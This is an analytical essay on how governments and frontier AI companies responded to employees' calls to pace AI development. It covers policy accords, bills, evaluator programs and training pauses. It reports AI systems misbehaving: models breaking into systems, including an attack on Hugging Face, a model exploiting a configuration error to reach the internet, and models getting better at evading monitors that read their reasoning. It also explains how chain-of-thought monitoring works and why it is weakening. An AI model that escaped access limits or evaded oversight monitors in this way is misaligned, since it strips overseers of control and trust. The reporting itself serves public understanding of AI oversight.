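These cases show that the US government can hold back a finished model, at least for a few weeks, but that is different from controlling the pace of progress. If a company finishes a new model every six months and the government holds each one for a month, the public still gets a new model every six months, each a month late. The company can use each model to help build the next one from the day it is finished. The delay would slow that work only if lost sales left the company with less money for chips.

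### Did the White House answer the employees?

The White House is not known to have responded directly to the statement in July or August. Sam Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials but did not say how they replied.

The administration finished its testing framework in early August, about a week after the statement, but kept it secret. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI as well as how people use it. If it does influence development, it might come closer to the employees' request than checks before release do, but the public can't tell. In mid-October, Conner still listed basic open questions, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release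 information about the framework.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That seems fair, since any company thinking of declining to take part would remember what happened to Anthropic in June.

The secrecy also limits how much the framework could help with pacing, because nobody who hasn't seen the terms can be confident that rivals are keeping to them. Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would make the employees' request harder to fulfill, because an international effort would need other governments to examine models, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does.

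### Trump rejects a slowdown

President Trump made his first clear statement on September 13, after Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had asked the industry to slow down. He told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. NPR reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also rejected a slowdown that day.

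*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation to keep the US ahead. Trump and his allies dismiss AI executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving. David Sacks, for example, accused the companies of wanting a cartel.

Trump was answering executives who wanted to slow down, whereas the employees had asked only for the means to do so. He could have rejected a slowdown and still agreed to develop the means for one, which is the kind of compromise the employees' wording was meant to allow. Tools that could verify a slowdown would also show the US what Chinese developers were doing, which should appeal to a president who thinks the winner takes everything. But he has not made this distinction in public, and developing the means to slow down would be in tension with his promise to win.

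### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

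1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
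4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates none. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Basu, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

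The table compares the accord with the request in *Pacing the Frontier*.

| The employees asked for | The accord offers |
|---|---|
| Support from the US government | The president's backing, with the companies doing the work and policing themselves |
| An international effort | Nothing; all six companies are American |
| Technical tools | Monitoring inside each company, with no way for one company to check on another |
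| Governance tools | Audits, board oversight and regular meetings about standards |
| The ability to "deliberately pace" the frontier | No limit on speed and no procedure for setting one |
| A focus on automated AI development | Controls during training, but no separate rule for AI systems that do AI research |
| Something built on the monitoring of releases | Controls that begin before release |

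The accord improves on release monitoring because its first layer covers training and would have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

The accord's provision for outside auditors is the one most likely to become useful for pacing. If auditors checked every company against the same standard and published the results, each company would know whether its rivals were keeping their promises. But under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the reported terms require the company to show the findings to the government or its competitors. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord.

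### The task force sets dates

In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

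The task force first acted in response to an accident. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The task force first met officially on October 15. The meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which would end in mid-February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The president's science advisers will write a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical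 infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to what worried the employees. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

In December, the six companies agreed with the task force on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

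These dates make the accord easier to judge, because in January anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But they have almost no effect on how fast companies develop AI, since a company could meet all five commitments on time while doubling the pace of its research.

The US government has been quicker to strengthen defenses against AI than to consider slowing its development. In early December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography. The employees had asked for an option to buy time for security measures such as this, but the agency called for doing the work faster.

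There are also doubts about who directs the government's testers. The Commerce Department's testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had the center's officials report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be independent. Closer ties could help the center get the president's attention, but could also discourage its staff from reporting a danger that would justify the slowdown he has rejected.

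### Would any bill in Congress allow pacing?

The first serious bill came on July 23, five days before the statement, when three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act. They presented it as a risk-based national framework, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that was heavily criticized for overriding state laws. The July bill would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, and it included a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

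The executives' calls for a slowdown made AI a more urgent subject in September. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill the two had introduced a year earlier would have required developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing program before deploying them. Such a program could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not control the pace of development.

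The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

By early December there were three other detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, about two weeks after releasing an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

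The three bills, none of which has become law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place, which matters because state legislators took up pacing before Congress did.

| Bill | Main powers | Would it create a means of pacing? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards | Hardly; it would act on one model at a time |
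| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | For releases, but not for research inside a company |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Embed government evaluators, set safety standards and limit growth in capabilities | Yes, for companies under US law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development | It would stop development instead of controlling its speed |

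The MONITOR Act would mostly formalize what the administration has been doing since June. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would have government evaluators test models both before companies use them internally and before release.

Of the four, only the SAFE AI Act comes close to what the employees asked for. It would let the Commerce Department's testing center require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" when developing frontier models. The center could also require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

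Being able to limit inputs such as chips is important because estimates of capability growth are still as rough as METR's was for Anthropic. A sensible regulator would probably enforce a limit on inputs and measure capabilities to judge when that limit needed changing.

The draft's worst problem is its schedule. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill became law by the end of January 2027, those measures would not apply until the end of July 2028. That is later than both OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher and the AI Futures Project's forecast.

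The bill would also let the testing center set limits without requiring it to. That matches the employees' request for an option, but a center taking direction from a president opposed to slowing down could leave the power unused.

The ban on superintelligence, by contrast, is too broad. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that it would criminalize AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would address the danger the employees described more directly. But the employees asked for control over the speed of automated development, and many of them would not support forbidding it. A new department might eventually run a pacing scheme, if Congress gave it that job.

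### What did the elections change?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor, and Trahan, Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs will all be in the majority.

The bills will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. Trahan has said she is still talking with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, but he has not formally joined the new version.

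After the election, the newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It found little sign that AI was a deciding issue for voters outside some local races and ballot measures, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety did well. Transformer also published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, responded to such worries by urging his party to offer safeguards that, in Transformer's summary, "still let America move fast".

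Republicans who think like Moran might accept evaluations and emergency powers more readily than a limit on the pace of AI development, so the most likely law in the next two years is one that lets the government stop a particular dangerous model. Such a law would be a real change from voluntary promises, but it would not give the employees most of what they asked for.

In September, Garekar wrote that major AI safety legislation seemed unlikely before a serious incident. After the election, that prediction looks too pessimistic about Congress, though it may still be right about the president.

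### Has China responded?

There is little public evidence of talks between the US and China about pacing. The White House has taken steps toward an incident hotline, which could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. The hotline would not limit what either country builds, but officials who got used to reporting accidents to each other would find it easier to discuss limits later.

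Garekar describes China as pursuing its own approach to AI governance. China made its most prominent international proposal in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization. The action plan the government published at the same time gives the United Nations a central role and emphasizes access to AI for developing countries. It includes work on safety standards but sets no limit on the speed of development.

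The Chinese government favors international rules that would not slow it down, while the US government wants to stay ahead and is wary of any international rules. Neither has offered what the employees asked for. China's position is slightly more compatible with their request, because a country that already wants common safety standards could add limits to them. It is unclear whether China would do so while it is behind the US.

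Recent hearings in Congress have also shown that AI chips are hard to track, a practical obstacle to slowing AI development. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers in December that he had been unaware that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia had shipped there. Inspectors verifying a slowdown would have to trace such chips too. If Congress requires better tracking to enforce export controls, it may also build part of the technical infrastructure for pacing.

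### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that the text was too weak.

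OpenAI and Anthropic joined, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not, so the governments that signed have little direct control over frontier AI development. Shared alerts would still be useful, and might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face trace the July attack sooner.

Al Jazeera reports that on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. This is the broadest official call for international action since the statement. A pacing agreement would need that kind of oversight, but a framework for managing risks would not necessarily control the speed of AI development.

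Guterres also has little power to bring the idea about. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Only member states can agree to it. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, but the panel assesses evidence and cannot set limits. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the US totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The December deadlines came out of a meeting with the companies, which Kratsios attended. Nothing suggests the administration has changed its mind.

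The one-year deadline also falls in November 2027. That would be fast for the United Nations and possibly too late for automated AI research.

### Which parts of the request have governments met?

The US government has made the most progress in expanding its monitoring of frontier models. It tests them before release, is building a system for reporting incidents, and has persuaded six companies to accept outside audits. The employees wanted their request to build on such work, so that part of the request is largely met, although the testing rules remain secret and the audits have not begun.

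The government has partly met the request for governance tools. The accord creates auditors and board committees, but no authority that could order the industry to slow down. The SAFE AI Act would create one, but it is still a draft. There has been much less progress on technical tools. The companies have promised to announce timetables for their own safety controls, but the government has announced no program to develop ways for rivals to verify each other's compliance.

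The US has not supported an international effort, though the hotline with China would be a small start. Other governments signed the Paris Call without the US.

Trump has refused to slow AI development, and his administration has in practice declined to prepare for a slowdown. The task force could still change that by recommending research on verification, which the accord does not prevent, before its 120 days run out in February.

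## Have the companies slowed down since the statement?

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice since July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. But both have released stronger models, and METR found that in October, the month after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was still developing AI about twice as fast as before. No two companies are publicly known to have slowed down together.

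### What did OpenAI stop?

Right after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

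OpenAI also paused because it had concluded on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The pause was therefore partly a matter of following existing policy. OpenAI called its evidence preliminary, and Astra training that met its new security requirements continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now plans to replace the policy.

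A second pause followed another accident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 23 the company said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access.

A rough calculation shows how much these pauses could have mattered. About 20 weeks passed between July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and early December. If OpenAI had doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic did, a complete two-week stop would still have left it with 1.8 times as much progress as at its old pace (2 × 18/20). The length of the second pause is not public, but it can't have been more than about seven and a half weeks. Adding a second pause that long would have reduced OpenAI's progress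 to roughly what it would have made at its old pace (2 × 10.5/20 ≈ 1.05). The calculation ignores the largest run, which waited longer than two weeks, and the smaller-scale training, which continued.

OpenAI's new monitoring could delay its work more than the August pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power a task needs, so the same chips can do about 17 percent less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2). If OpenAI monitored all its work, it would lose the equivalent of more than three weeks out of 20, and the slowdown would last as long as the monitors run.

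Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing in August. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one. That claim was already hard to believe, because Anthropic had begun disclosing break-ins by its own models on July 30. It has since adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one.

### What did their leaders promise?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the July signatories, wants pauses to become normal. In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, Pachocki (2026) writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling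 as needed".

Pachocki's most specific worry is about monitoring. OpenAI reads its models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions, and it tries not to train that reasoning directly, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. He says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages during training. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress.

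The same essay shows why OpenAI has not slowed down more. Pachocki writes that the company directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he isn't claiming that greatly accelerating this research is right for the whole field. Pachocki, who helps decide what OpenAI does, is making the signatories' argument about competition. OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" on the day he published the essay.

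Pachocki considers defense the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, since people will need capable AI to protect them from other AI. But this argument could justify almost any pace, because each stronger model creates a need for stronger defenses. He seems aware of this, and warns that the argument must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Amodei published his plan for pacing six days after the statement. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He also told employees that the company was considering slowing development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment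 on behalf of xAI.

### Have the evaluators moved in?

Anthropic began keeping its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams.

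OpenAI took two months and promised less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a pilot with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
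|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions and decides what qualifies |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | The first phase covers only that run |
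| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

It is unclear whether the run METR will examine is the one that OpenAI was holding back in August.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for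 such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI ran the pilot without being forced to, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the stronger promise Altman had made in September. His verdict is fair, because evaluators who work under these rules can answer the questions OpenAI has agreed to but are much less likely to discover a problem nobody told them to look for.

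The limit on Transluce matters most for pacing because the public will not see its results about internal models, the models that most worry the signatories. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it hopes for broader access in early 2027.

Anthropic's terms are better, but they also depend on the company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and its office is in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Using several evaluators would reduce the problem, but Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, points out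 that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods.

METR's November assessment also owes less to Amodei's pledge than it might seem, because the work took eleven weeks and so must have begun by August 20, more than three weeks before the pledge. Anthropic deserves credit for already allowing an unusually deep investigation, but the investigation doesn't prove that embedding works.

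Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Neither company has announced a delay because of an embedded evaluator's findings, and none of the reported terms would let an evaluator stop a training run.

### Did releases slow down?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That was 27 days after the company judged the model might have critical hacking capabilities, and 16 days after it said much of its work on Astra was still paused. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

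The intervals between releases do not show a clear change. GPT-5.6 Sol was public by July 21, at least six weeks before GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came two to three months after that. At Anthropic, Fable 5 was public by June 12, at least 150 days before Fable 5.2, but Claude Opus 5.5 came out in between. There are too few releases to identify a trend. Companies also decide what counts as a new version, and the US government affected the timing of some summer releases.

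Gains per release did not obviously shrink either. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, against about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. But this is only one test, and Fable and Opus are separate lines of models, so part of the gap may not reflect progress since September.

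Even a clear slowdown in releases would not prove that development had slowed. On September 8, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

Outsiders need regular data from inside the companies to detect a slowdown. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's recent decision to publish figures over time on its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text. A slowdown would be much easier to see if every company published such figures on a fixed schedule and included unreleased models.

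The November release also fits poorly with Pachocki's essay, in which he wrote that confidence in safety must constrain scaling. Two months later, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have had good reasons to consider the model safe enough, including other safeguards, but it released the model even though the ability to monitor models seems to have worsened in the way Pachocki feared.

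### What about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Only individuals signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although Axios wrote in August that all the frontier companies had joined forces to sign it. None of the first 1,134 signers worked for xAI. Google, Meta and xAI have said less about pacing than Anthropic and OpenAI have, and none of the three is publicly known to have paused training for safety or to have promised evaluators employee-like access.

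Google DeepMind is the closest of the three to Anthropic and OpenAI, since it had joined their safety talks by September. Mark Zuckerberg has shown no public interest in a slowdown. Under the White House accord, all three companies have agreed to hire outside auditors. This is a weaker check than embedded evaluators, but more than these companies had offered before.

### Pressure from staff

Some employees have concluded that their companies will not change course. Jacob Coxon, who signed the July statement, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best,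 but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days later. He attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, not to Coxon's resignation. The resignation may have affected the timing, but there is no evidence that it did.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The August pause supports the second claim, though OpenAI has mostly slowed down after something went wrong or a model came close to a limit.

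On October 8, Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. Companies still depend on skilled researchers, so a large departure could slow them down, and people who have left can usually speak more freely. But each departure also leaves fewer people inside who would object to a reckless decision or report one. A handful of resignations spread over several months is probably the worst outcome, because the company loses its critics without losing much capacity. His advice would work best if many people followed it at once, so employees face the same coordination problem as the companies.

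Current employees are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Many employees no longer believe that their company's strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are, but they show that the debate inside the companies now goes beyond the July request for an option to slow down.

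OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Are they preparing to slow down together?

The companies may be preparing a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic has let evaluators in, OpenAI has started to, three of the leading companies have been meeting about safety, and OpenAI has shown that it can stop a large training run. A less generous reading is that the July statement let the companies look responsible while they kept racing and waited for the government to act.

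The releases don't show whether a company wants a joint slowdown, because even one that sincerely did would keep releasing models until it had an agreement. Better evidence is whether a company takes steps that would make an agreement easier without putting it far behind its competitors. A company that wanted an agreement would take those steps early.

Anthropic does fairly well by this standard, though it withheld most of METR's best evidence. OpenAI does worse. It did not let evaluators read internal messages, even though doing so would not have delayed any model. Alex Bores, one of the state legislators who called for a pacing framework, also accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it wants shared rules, and mandatory audits would help it trust its competitors, though the company might simply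 prefer a single federal law.

OpenAI's pauses were more than empty gestures, because they set back its own research considerably. But OpenAI paused in response to its own accidents and risks, and it resumed when it was satisfied with its own fixes. Nothing public suggests that either pause was a first step toward a deal or that any rival slowed down in return. The best description of the period is that the two leading companies have begun to build parts of a verification system while competing about as hard as before.

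Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If the proposal recommends access that a company could not later withdraw, Anthropic would be asking the government to bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.
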